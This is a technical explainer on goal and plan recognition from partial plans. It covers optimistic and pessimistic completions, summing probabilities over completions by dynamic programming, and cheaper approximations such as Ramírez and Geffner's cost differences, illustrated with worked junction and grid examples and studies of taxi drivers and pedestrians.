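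Even planners that scored only finished plans had to deal with partial ones, because they built plans one action at a time. A planner that always extended the sequence with the best score so far could miss the best finished plan. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues therefore let the search continue after it had found a solution, trying all plans without loops up to a cost limit. During the search, their program compared each partial plan with a way of reaching the same intermediate state in the observer's model.

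That comparison can guide a search, but it would be a poor model of someone trying to infer a goal, because it in effect treats the intermediate square as the goal. For example, moving left twice (LL) is the best way to reach the square two to the left of the start, so LL gets a perfect score even though the hand is moving directly away from the green object.

### Optimistic and pessimistic completions

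A more promising approach is to judge a prefix by the complete plans it could still become. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues call a prefix explicable if at least one of its completions fits the observer's model. They add that a more pessimistic observer could require every completion to fit. In 2020, Sreedharan and colleagues called these options optimistic and pessimistic completions.

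When the distance is the difference in cost, an optimistic observer assumes the agent will finish in as few moves as possible from now on, and counts how many moves it will have wasted in total.

| Moves seen | Cost so far | Least possible waste if the goal is red | Least possible waste if the goal is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| L, R | 2 | 2 | 2 |

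This clearly improves on using the cost so far, since a move to the left now counts against green and a move to the right against red. But after FF, the optimistic observer rates red and green equally likely, whereas the strict observer rates red twice as likely as green. The optimistic observer checks whether a good completion exists but ignores how likely an agent with that goal was to begin this way.

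The optimistic test can also accept far too many prefixes. If the observer accepts any plan that eventually reaches the goal, every prefix on the small table passes, because the hand can always turn around. If the observer accepts only optimal plans, the test rejects more prefixes, but it still treats a prefix with one good completion the same as a prefix with many.

A pessimistic observer has the opposite problem, because it rejects every unfinished prefix on the table. After FFR, for example, the hand is one square away from the green object and has wasted no moves. It could still move left next, so at least one completion is wasteful, and the observer rejects the prefix. There is also no largest possible distance, since the hand could wander indefinitely before finishing. The pessimistic test is more useful where an agent has few options left, such as in a corridor where it cannot turn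 back.

In both tests, a single completion can decide the result, even if the agent is very unlikely to choose it. In 2020, Sreedharan and colleagues proposed considering all completions instead and weighting each by its probability.

### Who made the assumption

The footnote about earlier works appears in a comparison with earlier definitions of explicability. The same paper defines legibility and predictability in terms of prefixes and cites earlier work on both. Out of context, the footnote could wrongly suggest that nobody had dealt with partial plans before 2020.

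Plan recognition, the branch of AI that infers plans and goals from observed actions, had long worked with incomplete observations. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, for instance, had shown by 2010 how to do this with ordinary planning programs. Baker and colleagues introduced their inverse-planning models in 2007 to infer goals from "incomplete or ambiguous sequences of behavior". Their softmax rule scores one move at a time, so it doesn't need a finished plan. Dragan and Srinivasa's work on legible motion also needed an observer who could judge an unfinished movement.

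The complete-plan assumption appeared mainly in explicable planning, where it came largely from one research group. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University co-wrote all four papers above that score plans by their distance or cost relative to an expected plan.

These papers did take some account of prefixes. Zhang and colleagues had people label a robot's actions one at a time, without seeing what came next. In their example, a rover has to put a resource in storage and observe two locations. After it picks up the resource, the observer expects it to go to the storage area. It goes elsewhere, which the observer can still explain as a trip to one of the locations. When it then turns back, the observer can no longer explain what it is doing. The observer's confusion depends on when each action happens, but the final score is the share of explicable actions in the whole plan, so a confusing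 first step counts as much as a confusing last one.

Their planner also had to score unfinished plans while searching. It filled in the missing steps with a simplified plan, which might not work, and scored the result as if it were complete. The simplified plan is only one possible completion, and the planner used it to speed up the search rather than to represent what a person would expect.

Legibility can also be defined for whole plans, not just prefixes. The 2024 book by Sreedharan and colleagues scores a whole plan's legibility by how many of the observer's models the plan is compatible with. This makes sense if the observer cannot see everything the robot does. Someone who hears a robot moving in the next room may not know what it was doing even after it has finished.

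## How is the likelihood of a prefix summed over its completions?

Even on the small table, the hand can finish in endlessly many ways, but the sum of their probabilities has a simple form that a computer can work out without listing any plans. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to guess where taxi drivers were going. Twelve years later, Sreedharan and colleagues recommended it in a footnote for explicable plans.

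### From complete plans to prefixes

For an agent that starts in state S with goal G, the exponential rule for complete plans is

P(plan | G) = exp(−β × cost of the plan) / Z_G(S)

Z_G(S) is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over every plan from S to G. Dividing each plan's term by this sum makes the probabilities of all these plans add up to one. Z_G(s) is the same sum over every plan from any other state s to G.

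Suppose the observer has seen a prefix that took the agent from S to s. Its likelihood is the total probability of the complete plans that begin with it. Each of them consists of the prefix and a completion, and its cost is the cost so far plus the cost of the completion. The factor exp(−β × cost so far) is therefore common to all of them, and the observer can take it outside the sum. What remains inside is the sum over all completions from s, which is Z_G(s). This gives

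P(prefix | G) = exp(−β × cost so far) × Z_G(s) / Z_G(S)

If action costs don't depend on the goal, the first factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The observer then needs only Z_G(s) / Z_G(S) for each goal, which compares the ways of reaching G from the current state s with the ways of reaching it from the start S.

The derivation assumes that costs add along the path and that the ways of finishing depend only on the current state. If a rule stopped the hand from visiting the same square twice, the hand's remaining options would depend on where it had been, and the observer would have to include the visited squares in the state.

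### A junction with two destinations

Suppose an agent starts at S and is equally likely to be heading for A or B. A step of cost 1 takes it to a junction, J. From J, one route of cost 3 leads to A, and four routes, each of cost 4, lead to B. Two other routes from S avoid J, one to A and one to B, each of cost 5. The observer uses β = 1 and sees the agent step to J.

| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
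| Complete routes through J | one of cost 4 | four of cost 5 |
| Complete routes avoiding J | one of cost 5 | one of cost 5 |
| Z_G(J) | e⁻³ = 0.0498 | 4e⁻⁴ = 0.0733 |
| Z_G(S) | e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ = 0.0251 | 5e⁻⁵ = 0.0337 |
| Likelihood of the step to J | 0.731 | 0.800 |

The probability of A is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.800) = 0.477. The step to J makes A slightly less likely than before, even though the lowest-cost route on the whole map goes through J to A. With β = 1, the four routes from J to B have the same total weight as a single route of cost 4 − ln 4, or about 2.61, so B is in effect closer to J than A is.

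Which goal is likelier depends on β. All five routes to B cost the same, so an agent heading for B goes through J four times out of five whatever β is. An agent heading for A goes through J with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β), which rises as the observer expects more careful agents. A becomes the likelier goal when this probability exceeds 0.8, which happens once β is above ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 2 the probability that the goal is A is 0.52, and for very large β it approaches 0.56.

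### Why the observer divides by the sum at the start

Before the agent moves, the current state is still S, so the ratio is 1 for every goal and the observer correctly keeps the prior. An observer who left out the denominator would give A a probability of only 0.43 before seeing any movement, because Z_A(S) is smaller than Z_B(S). After the step to J, they would give it 0.40.

Leaving out the denominator is equivalent to using a prior that favours goals that are nearby or have many routes. On the small table, it would give the red object a higher starting probability just because it is one move closer. Such a prior may be reasonable, since people run a lot of short errands, but it belongs in P(goal), where somebody can check it against data.

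The denominator also includes routes the agent has passed up. Suppose the route to B that avoids J had a cost of 2 instead of 5. Nothing would change beyond the junction, but an agent heading for B would now usually take that route. The likelihood of the step to J given B would drop from 0.80 to 0.17, and the probability of A would rise to 0.81. Participants in the maze experiments made a similar inference when an alien went round a wall instead of through the gap.

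### Computing the sums backwards from the goal

At the goal itself nothing remains to be done, so Z_G(G) = 1. From any other state the agent has to take some action first, and the observer can group the ways of reaching the goal by that action:

Z_G(s) = Σ exp(−β × cost of a) × Z_G(state after a)

The sum runs over the actions a available in s. For goal B in the junction example, Z_B(J) is 0.0733. One step earlier, Z_B(S) is 0.0337, which is the sum of e⁻¹ × 0.0733 for the step to J and e⁻⁵ for the route that avoids J.

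This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving each of its overlapping parts once. A road that splits in two and rejoins ten times has 1,024 routes, but the recursion visits each fork only once. Where states can recur, the computer can start with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else and apply the formula repeatedly. After T rounds, the sums cover all plans of up to T actions. The recursion is also a set of linear equations, so the computer can instead solve for all the sums at once. *Arc travel time and path choice model estimation subsumed* (2022) writes these equations as z = Mz + b, where z lists the sums for all states, M holds the weights of the single steps, and b is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

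Working backwards takes one run for each possible goal, so working forwards is quicker when there are thousands of possible destinations. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses one run from the start and one from the current position to get the sums over paths to every destination.

This method predates both papers on taxi drivers. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, trace the idea of working without a list of routes to a traffic model that Dial published in 1971. Transport researchers now use a family of such models, called recursive logit, to predict which roads people will take.

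### The same answer one step at a time

Each term in the recursion is the weight of all the plans that begin with a particular action. Dividing it by the total gives the probability of that action:

P(a | s, G) = exp(−β × cost of a) × Z_G(state after a) / Z_G(s)

Multiplying these probabilities along a prefix gives the formula for the whole prefix. The Z in each step's numerator cancels the Z in the next step's denominator, so the only Z terms left are Z_G(current state) and Z_G(S). An observer can therefore update after every step and get the same result as by summing over complete plans.

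This holds only if the stepwise rule adds the soft cost-to-go from the next state to each action's own cost. The soft cost-to-go from a state s is −ln Z_G(s) / β. It is never higher than the true cost-to-go, and each additional route lowers it. With these costs, the softmax rule from the maze studies gives the probabilities above. The softmax observer on the small table used the lowest cost of finishing instead of the soft cost-to-go, so it ignored the number of ways to finish.

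Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths between two places. Two of the paths share a first stretch and then fork, and the third is separate from the start. A stepwise rule based on the lowest cost gives the two possible first moves equal probability, so the separate path gets one half and the others get one quarter each. In the opposite direction the forks come in different places, so the same three paths can get different probabilities. The whole-plan model gives each path one third in both directions, because it makes the shared first stretch twice as likely as the separate path when two paths continue from it.

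For the same reason, the observers in the small-table example disagree after two forward moves (FF), when the softmax observer gives the green object a probability of 0.50 and the strict observer gives it 0.33. If the table is wide enough that its edges don't matter, an observer who sums over all plans with β = 1 gives the green object 0.37. This is slightly higher than the strict observer's figure because the sum includes wasteful plans.

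### When there are infinitely many plans

If the agent can never return to an earlier state, as when every move takes it closer to the goal, there are finitely many plans, so the sum is finite. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) states this for road networks without cycles. With cycles there are infinitely many plans, but the sum can still be finite, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds to 1. A worked example in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) has two routes of each length, starting at two links, and each extra link halves a route's weight. The two shortest routes each have a probability of 1/4, the next two 1/8 each, and so on.

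The sum diverges if the number of routes grows faster than their weights shrink. On a very wide version of the small table, each additional sideways move roughly doubles the number of routes and divides the weight of each by e^β. The sum is finite only if e^β is greater than 2, so β must be above about 0.69. An observer who sums over complete plans therefore has no answer for β = 0.5 or β = 0, whereas the stepwise observer had sensible answers for both because it only compares the three moves available on the current square.

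Ziebart and colleagues point out that a positive cost for every step therefore does not guarantee a finite sum. They add that costs learned from real trips avoid the problem if all the trips ended, because the costs that best fit such trips always give a finite sum.

Loops with a low cost can distort the likelihood well before the sum diverges. Suppose the agent can wait at J any number of times, at a cost of 0.1 each time. Each number of waits now makes a separate plan, and with β = 1 these extra plans multiply both sums at J by about 10.5. The likelihood of the step to J rises to 0.97 for A and 0.98 for B, so the step hardly distinguishes the two goals. In effect, the observer expects agents to go to J because so many plans include waiting there. If waiting had zero cost, the sum would be infinite for every β.

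One remedy is a horizon, a limit on the length of a plan, as used in the taxi models. A horizon makes every sum finite, but if the number of routes grows with length faster than their weights shrink, almost all of the probability goes to plans close to the limit. The observer would then expect the agent to wander until it had nearly reached the limit. A horizon also makes the agent's remaining options depend on how many moves it has already made.

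Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, handle this dependence by including in the state how much of a time or energy allowance the traveller has used. Their model excludes routes that no traveller could take, such as those that miss a deadline or run out of energy. They prove that the equations then have a single solution if costs are positive and come in discrete amounts. This makes the problem larger, because the same junction counts as a different state for each amount used.

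### When actions have random outcomes

Suppose a golfer can choose between a safe shot, which always leaves 4 more strokes, and a risky one, which leaves none half the time and 10 the other half. The risky shot is the worse choice in expectation, since it leaves 5 strokes on average.

In their 2008 algorithm, Ziebart and colleagues average Z over the possible outcomes of an action. They describe this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. With β = 1, the risky shot gets a weight of about 0.5, nearly all of it from the lucky outcome, and the safe shot gets e⁻⁴, or 0.018. The rule therefore predicts that the player will take the risk 96% of the time, almost as though the player could choose the lucky outcome.

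Averaging the soft cost-to-go instead of Z fixes this. The risky shot then counts as 5 strokes and the safe one as 4, and the player takes the risky shot 27% of the time. Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) developed the theory for agents that learn of events only as they happen. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) uses the resulting equations to model pedestrians.

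When outcomes are random, the Zs no longer cancel in pairs, because the state the agent reaches may be better or worse than the average. The observer therefore has to multiply the action probabilities step by step. The outcome probabilities are the same for every goal once the action is known, so they still cancel in Bayes' rule.

### Taxi drivers and pedestrians

Ziebart and colleagues justify the exponential rule with the principle of maximum entropy. If drivers cover 136.3 miles of interstate and cross 12 bridges in a month, a model of those drivers should produce the same totals on average for the same trips. Many models would, including one that avoids the interstate on every trip but one and then drives in circles on it. The principle selects the model that spreads its probability as evenly as the totals allow. That model has the exponential form, with a cost for each kind of road and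 turn. Learning these costs from the trips is called inverse reinforcement learning. The learned costs already reflect how careful the drivers are, so no separate β is needed.

The data came from GPS devices in the taxis of 25 drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. Given the destination, the model predicted 93.2% of 55,725 turns correctly by adding up the probabilities of all routes that began with each turn. Among models based on how often drivers had made each turn before, the best predicted 86.2% correctly.

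In the harder task, the models received only the first part of each of 1,881 trips, with no information about how much of the trip was left, and predicted where it would end. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations.

| Method | 10% of trip seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past turns, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
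| Predestination, 40 × 40 grid | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
| Predestination, 80 × 80 grid | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Sum over routes, average position | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |
| Sum over routes, likeliest destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |

Predestination, an earlier system, divides the map into cells and measures how efficient the route so far would be as a way to reach each one. Its results also use the average position of the possible destinations as the guess. Summing over routes did clearly better early in the trip, but the finer version of Predestination was slightly ahead 60% and 80% of the way through. Early on, guessing the average position worked much better than guessing the most likely destination, because no single destination was very probable.

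These results are good evidence that the calculation works on a real road network, but little evidence of how much the summing itself contributes, because Predestination also bases its predictions on efficiency. The route model also used learned driver preferences, actual roads instead of cells, and information about traffic and the time of day. Ziebart and colleagues suggest that any of these may explain its lead. Taxi drivers are also unusually hard to predict, since they go to far more places than most people.

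Sometimes the sums don't identify a single goal. In an example from the other 2008 paper, a taxi with five possible destinations heads west. This almost rules out the three eastern destinations, but the choice between the two western ones depends largely on the prior.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the approach to pedestrians so that a robot could reach its goal quickly without getting in their way. The model assigns costs to features of the surroundings rather than to particular locations, so it still works after furniture is moved. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), the model covers all possible destinations and takes their priors from paths people walked earlier.

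This way of learning finds costs that make complete routes probable, but those costs may not be the best ones for the observer's task, which is to identify the goal from an incomplete route. Gaurav and Ziebart, in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, argue that this mismatch can harm predictions, and they train their model to identify the goal directly.

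### Do people count routes?

An observer who compared only the best route through J with the best route avoiding it would give A a probability of 0.59, instead of the 0.477 given by the full sum. With β = 1, B is more probable than A only if the observer counts B's four routes as equivalent to more than e (about 2.7) separate routes.

There is good reason to doubt that people simply count routes, because the number of routes depends on how finely the space is divided. If each square of the small table is cut into four, the red object is four squares forward and two to the left, and the green object is four forward and four to the right. Red now has 15 shortest plans and green has 70, and only one plan for each object starts by moving straight forward to the objects' row. After this movement, the strict observer's probability of green is 0.18, compared with 0.33 with the original squares.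 The probability changes even though the hand's movement and the objects' positions are the same, and a person watching the table would not see the squares.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether the number of similar alternatives affects which route people choose. Participants chose a route around an obstacle in a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 participants had the same left route but three similar routes on the right. If every route counted separately, the share going left should have dropped to 23%, and if the three counted as one, it should have stayed at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%. The three routes together attracted about as many people as 1.3 separate routes would have, although with so few participants the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

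Bobu and colleagues instead propose dividing the weight of each route by a measure of how many similar routes surround it. Four nearly identical routes to B would then count for little more than one, while four quite different ones would keep most of their weight. This requires choosing which features make two routes similar, and a poor choice could bring the old problem back. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) penalizes each junction by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of roads leaving it. If J had only the four roads to B, a penalty of ln 4 would exactly cancel the advantage of having four.

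The taxi data give some support to counting. Ziebart and colleagues compared their whole-route model with a stepwise one that used the lowest cost to the destination. The whole-route model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the stepwise model. It also gave the actual routes at least twice the probability on average. But each model learned its own road costs, so the difference may not come from counting alone.

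Choosing a route is also a different task from judging someone else's. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, inference was most accurate when the observer assumed the agent's actual rule for choosing. To infer people's goals, a robot therefore needs a model of how they choose routes. To make its own goal clear to them, it needs a model of how they interpret routes, including their mistakes.

Sreedharan and colleagues came closer to testing observers. They showed people the same robot path on two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more plans for reaching the goal. The 22 participants who had understood the task rated the path from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Their average rating was 8.2 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). This suggests that observers take into account how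 many better plans the robot passed up, as the denominator requires. But the participants saw both maps side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the alternatives, and they rated their surprise at a path instead of inferring a goal from the beginning of one.

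## What can be done when there are too many completions to sum?

The exact sum requires a value for every state the agent could pass through. The taxi models handled over 300,000 road segments, but planning problems can be far larger, because a state is a combination of facts and every extra fact can double the number of combinations. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a test problem with about 10³⁰ states, in which the observer must work out what a hacker is trying to do to a group of servers. For a robot arm, the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many movements.

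Planning programs can often find a low-cost plan in such problems after examining a tiny fraction of the states. The cheapest-completion approximation therefore replaces the sum over completions with its largest term, which belongs to the lowest-cost completion. An observer can also use several low-cost plans, or draw plans at random. The junction example is small enough to compare these approximations with the exact probability of A, which was 0.477 after the step to J.

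### Keeping only the goals that fit

In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) showed how a planner can find every goal that a perfectly rational agent might have. A goal remains possible if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. In their example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and, some time later, from F to G. Some optimal plans for I and K include both moves, but no optimal plan for C does, which rules out C.

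To check a goal, the planner compares an optimal plan for reaching it with the best plan that also includes the observed actions. It keeps the goal if the second plan is also optimal. The observer can't use this test to choose between I and K, and a single wasted step can eliminate every goal.

### With and without the observed actions

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner now finds two costs. The lowest cost of a plan that reaches G and contains the observed actions in order is c(G, O), and the lowest cost of a plan that reaches G without doing so is c(G, not O). The likelihood depends on the difference between them:

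Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

If the two plans cost the same, the likelihood is 0.5. It falls towards 0 as the observed actions add more to the cost of reaching the goal. If no plan can reach the goal without the observed actions, the cost of doing without them is infinite and the likelihood is 1.

The formula follows from the exponential rule for complete plans if the observer counts only the optimal plan among those that contain the observed actions and the optimal plan among those that don't. Their weights are exp(−β × c(G, O)) and exp(−β × c(G, not O)). The likelihood is the first weight divided by the sum of the two.

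An ordinary planner has no option for requiring or forbidding a sequence of actions, so Ramírez and Geffner leave the planner unchanged and write the observations into the problem. They add one new fact for each observed action. The first observed action makes its fact true. Each later one makes its fact true only if the fact for the previous observation already holds, so the last fact becomes true only after the whole sequence has happened in order. The planner then solves the problem twice for each goal, once with the last fact added to the goal and once with the requirement that this fact stay false.

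The method allows other actions between the observed ones, so it also works when the observer has missed some of the agent's actions. The exact formula for a prefix assumes the observer has seen every action so far.

In the junction example, the lowest-cost plan for A has a cost of 4 with the step to J and 5 without it. The difference is −1, so the likelihood is 0.731 with β = 1. For B, both costs are 5, so the likelihood is 0.5. The probability of A is then 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.5) = 0.594, instead of 0.477.

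The whole error comes from B. A has one route through J and one that avoids it, so keeping only the best route of each kind changes nothing. For B, four of the five equally good routes go through J, so the exact likelihood is 0.8. The approximation counts those four as one and gives 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner point out this weakness in their formula. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives the observations a probability of 0.5, while the exponential rule gives 0.25.

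They consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ in cost. A large β therefore does not make the approximation accurate when there are ties. In the junction example, the approximate probability of A approaches 0.67 as β grows, while the exact probability approaches 0.56.

### A walk that fits no goal

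An agent in an 11 by 11 grid starts at the middle of the bottom row and could be heading for any of six squares, labelled A to F. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. The agent reaches E, but its route is not part of a shortest path to any of the six squares, so the 2009 method would rule out all six.

The newer method ranks the goals instead. Up to the third step, A, B and C are the most likely. C and D are the most likely after the seventh, and only E remains likely after the eleventh. After six steps, C is already more likely than A because the observed moves add less to the cost of reaching it. The lowest-cost plan for A that includes those moves costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, while the lowest-cost plan that leaves them out costs 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. For C the difference is only about 0.8. With β = 1, these differences give likelihoods of 0.04 for A and 0.30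 for C.

Ramírez and Geffner then tested the method on six kinds of problem. A program made a plan for a hidden goal, and the observer received a sample of the plan's actions. The table gives averages for some of these tests, run with either an optimal planner or a fast one that stops at the first plan it finds. A success means the hidden goal was among the goals with the highest probability.

| Problem | Possible goals | Actions seen | Optimal planner: seconds | Optimal planner: successes | Goals tied for first | Fast planner: seconds | Fast planner: successes |
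|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 10% | 1,184 | 100% | 6.0 | 53 | 0% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 50% | 1,423 | 100% | 2.2 | 53 | 54% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 10% | 121 | 90% | 2.3 | 4.4 | 60% |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 50% | 813 | 100% | 1.2 | 5.4 | 100% |
| Attacks on servers | 15 | 10% | 26 | 100% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 100% |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 50% | 219 | 100% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 100% |

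With exact plan costs, the method nearly always ranked the hidden goal first, though often tied with others. How much accuracy was lost with a faster planner depended heavily on the problem. In the blocks problems, the quick plans were so far from optimal that the cost differences misled the observer. A planner that kept improving its plans for about four minutes succeeded as often as the optimal planner once the observer had seen 30% of the actions.

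The tests are less informative about watching an agent in progress, because a sample of 10% of a plan's actions can include a revealing one from near the end, which the first 10% would not. In four of the six kinds of problem, the hidden plans were also optimal, so only the other two tested the tolerance for wasteful behaviour that the method was meant to add.

### Estimating the costs without planning

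The observer has to call the planner twice for each goal and repeat those calls whenever the agent acts. E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith, in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates*, put the time this takes at 15 to 30 minutes even for fairly simple problems with blocks or packages, which is too long for a robot trying to help someone in a kitchen.

Their alternative estimates the costs from a plan graph, a layered chart of the facts that could become true after one step, two steps and so on. The program passes costs from layer to layer. Adding the costs of several facts would often give the wrong total, because one action may achieve two of them, or achieve one while undoing another. The program therefore keeps a correction for each pair of facts, equal to the cost of achieving both minus the sum of their separate costs.

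When the observer sees an action, the program removes everything in the chart that is incompatible with that action and recalculates the costs. It uses the new estimate for a goal in place of c(G, O). For c(G, not O), it uses the goal's estimated cost before the observations, since the two are usually equal.

E-Martín and colleagues report that this is much faster than calling a planner and still gives good results. But the corrections cover only pairs of facts, so the estimates can be wrong when three or more interact. Crossing out parts of the chart can also remove the agent's true goal. One version of the method then extends the chart again to bring back goals that are still possible.

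### Comparing the route so far with the best route

Roboticists arrived at a similar approximation for robot arms in a different way. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) studied a person who steers a robot arm with their body movements. The interface is clumsy, so the robot guesses which object the person wants and helps them reach it.

The simplest rule, which guesses that the goal is the object nearest to the hand, ignores where the hand came from. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore start from the exact ratio for a prefix, replacing the sums over plans with integrals over movements. These integrals are impractical to compute in many dimensions.

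Laplace's method approximates an integral of this kind from the neighbourhood of its largest value. The largest value belongs to the cheapest trajectory, whose cost is C*. Close to that trajectory, small changes make the cost rise roughly like the sides of a bowl, so a quadratic function describes it well. The integral of exp(−cost) over such a bowl has a known answer:

∫ exp(−C) ≈ exp(−C*) × constant / √|H|

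H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, and |H| is its determinant. A large determinant means the cost rises steeply around the best trajectory, so few other trajectories are nearly as good. The factor 1/√|H| therefore accounts for how many good trajectories there are, as the number of routes does at the junction.

If the cost is exactly quadratic, H does not depend on the goal and its effect cancels when the observer compares goals. What remains is

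P(G | prefix) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + V_G(Q))) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the cost-to-go from the current position Q, and V_G(S) is the cost-to-go from the start. The costs already include β. The observer compares the lowest cost of reaching the goal through the observed prefix with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. A goal loses probability if going through the prefix costs more. *Generating Legible Motion*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, uses the formula to calculate the goal probabilities in a score of how clearly a movement shows its goal. They note that Levine and Koltun independently proposed the same approximation in 2012.

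A cost based on squared speed is quadratic, so the Hessian cancels in open space. A cost that also penalises coming close to obstacles is not quadratic, and the range of nearly optimal movements around the best one may then differ from goal to goal. Keeping the Hessian would correct for part of this difference, but it would still miss good movements that pass on the other side of an obstacle, because a single quadratic approximation describes the cost only near one movement.

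The junction J lies on a shortest route to A, of length 4, and on a shortest route to B, of length 5. Going through J adds no distance for either goal, so the probability of A stays at 0.5.

| Method | Weight of the step to J if the goal is A | Weight if the goal is B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all routes | 0.731 | 0.800 | 0.477 |
| Cheapest route with J against cheapest without | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
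| Cheapest route through J against cheapest from S | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

The weights of 1 in the last row are too high for both goals, because the formula leaves out other routes unless they have a lower cost. The two errors partly cancel, and by luck the result is closer to the exact answer than 0.594 is, so this doesn't show that the formula is better. After two forward moves (FF) on the small table, both approximations give the green object a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.37 from the full sum.

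Both approximations work better when the costs differ clearly. If the route to B that avoids J had a cost of 2 instead of 5, they would give A probabilities of 0.94 and 0.95, compared with the exact 0.81, so they would identify the right goal but overstate its probability.

### When the current position is enough

In 2017, Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, worked out how closely the two approximations are related when the agent is moving through a known map. They replaced c(G, not O) with the ordinary optimal cost from the start, which leaves

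Δ = c(G, O) − c(G)

This is the wasted effort in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. If the observed route is wasteful, or if it is optimal but an equally good route avoids the observations, the best route without the observations is as good as the best route overall. The two differences therefore have different values only when every optimal route to the goal includes the observations.

Goal A at the junction is such a case, which is why the methods gave 0.594 and 0.5. E-Martín and colleagues find this behaviour of the original difference counterintuitive. In their small grid, the observed move is one of several good first moves towards one goal, where its likelihood is 0.50, and the only good first move towards the other, where its likelihood is 0.88. If both goals were one column further left, both likelihoods would be 0.50.

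Masters and Sardina consider the exception unimportant, and it never arose in the problems they generated at random from game maps and connected rooms. It may matter more outside navigation. If one goal requires a particular key and another can be reached just as easily with or without it, picking up the key is evidence for the first goal. The original difference reflects this, but the simpler one gives both goals the same score.

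The simpler difference is much faster to compute. When the observer had seen the first half of a wasteful route through connected rooms, each problem took an average of 2.4 seconds with the simpler difference and 32.0 with the original, and both gave the same probabilities. One reason for the speedup is that the optimal costs from the start do not change as the agent moves, so the program has to find them only once.

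Neither formula counts routes. In one of Masters and Sardina's examples, an agent starts along a route that is optimal for two goals. One goal has 2 optimal routes and the other has 3,003, so an observer who counted routes would strongly favour the first, but both formulas rate the two goals equally likely.

Masters and Sardina also proved that the ranking of the goals does not depend on how the agent reached its current position. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it raises every difference by the same amount. The order therefore depends only on

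cost-to-go from the current position − cost-to-go from the start

An airport could calculate this in advance for every entrance, gate and spot on the floor. Security staff could then watch the places where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination, instead of following everyone through the terminal.

Whether leaving out the cost so far also preserves the probabilities depends on the formula. It does in Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, where the cost so far cancels, as it does in the exact sum. In Ramírez and Geffner's, the 1 in the denominator prevents this cancellation. Masters and Sardina found that leaving out the cost so far changed the probabilities in most of their room problems, and that on large maps it made the goals look almost equally likely. Adding a large constant to every cost difference reduced the problem, because the exponential then outweighs the 1 and the formula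 behaves almost like Dragan and Srinivasa's.

The result is strange when an agent turns back. After the hand on the small table moves left and then right, it is back on its starting square, so the full sum and Dragan and Srinivasa's formula both give the green object 0.50 again. The softmax observer, who scored each move separately, still gave it only 0.37. An observer who thinks the agent may have changed its goal needs to know more than the current position, because the order of the moves then matters.

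### Keeping a few of the cheapest plans

The sum can be approximated by keeping several completions instead of one or all of them. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach for a robot that has to visit several targets in any order. The observer knows the task, sees the first t targets and tries to predict the order of the rest. A plan's t-predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the order the robot will actually follow. It equals the weight of that order divided by the total weight of all the possible orders.

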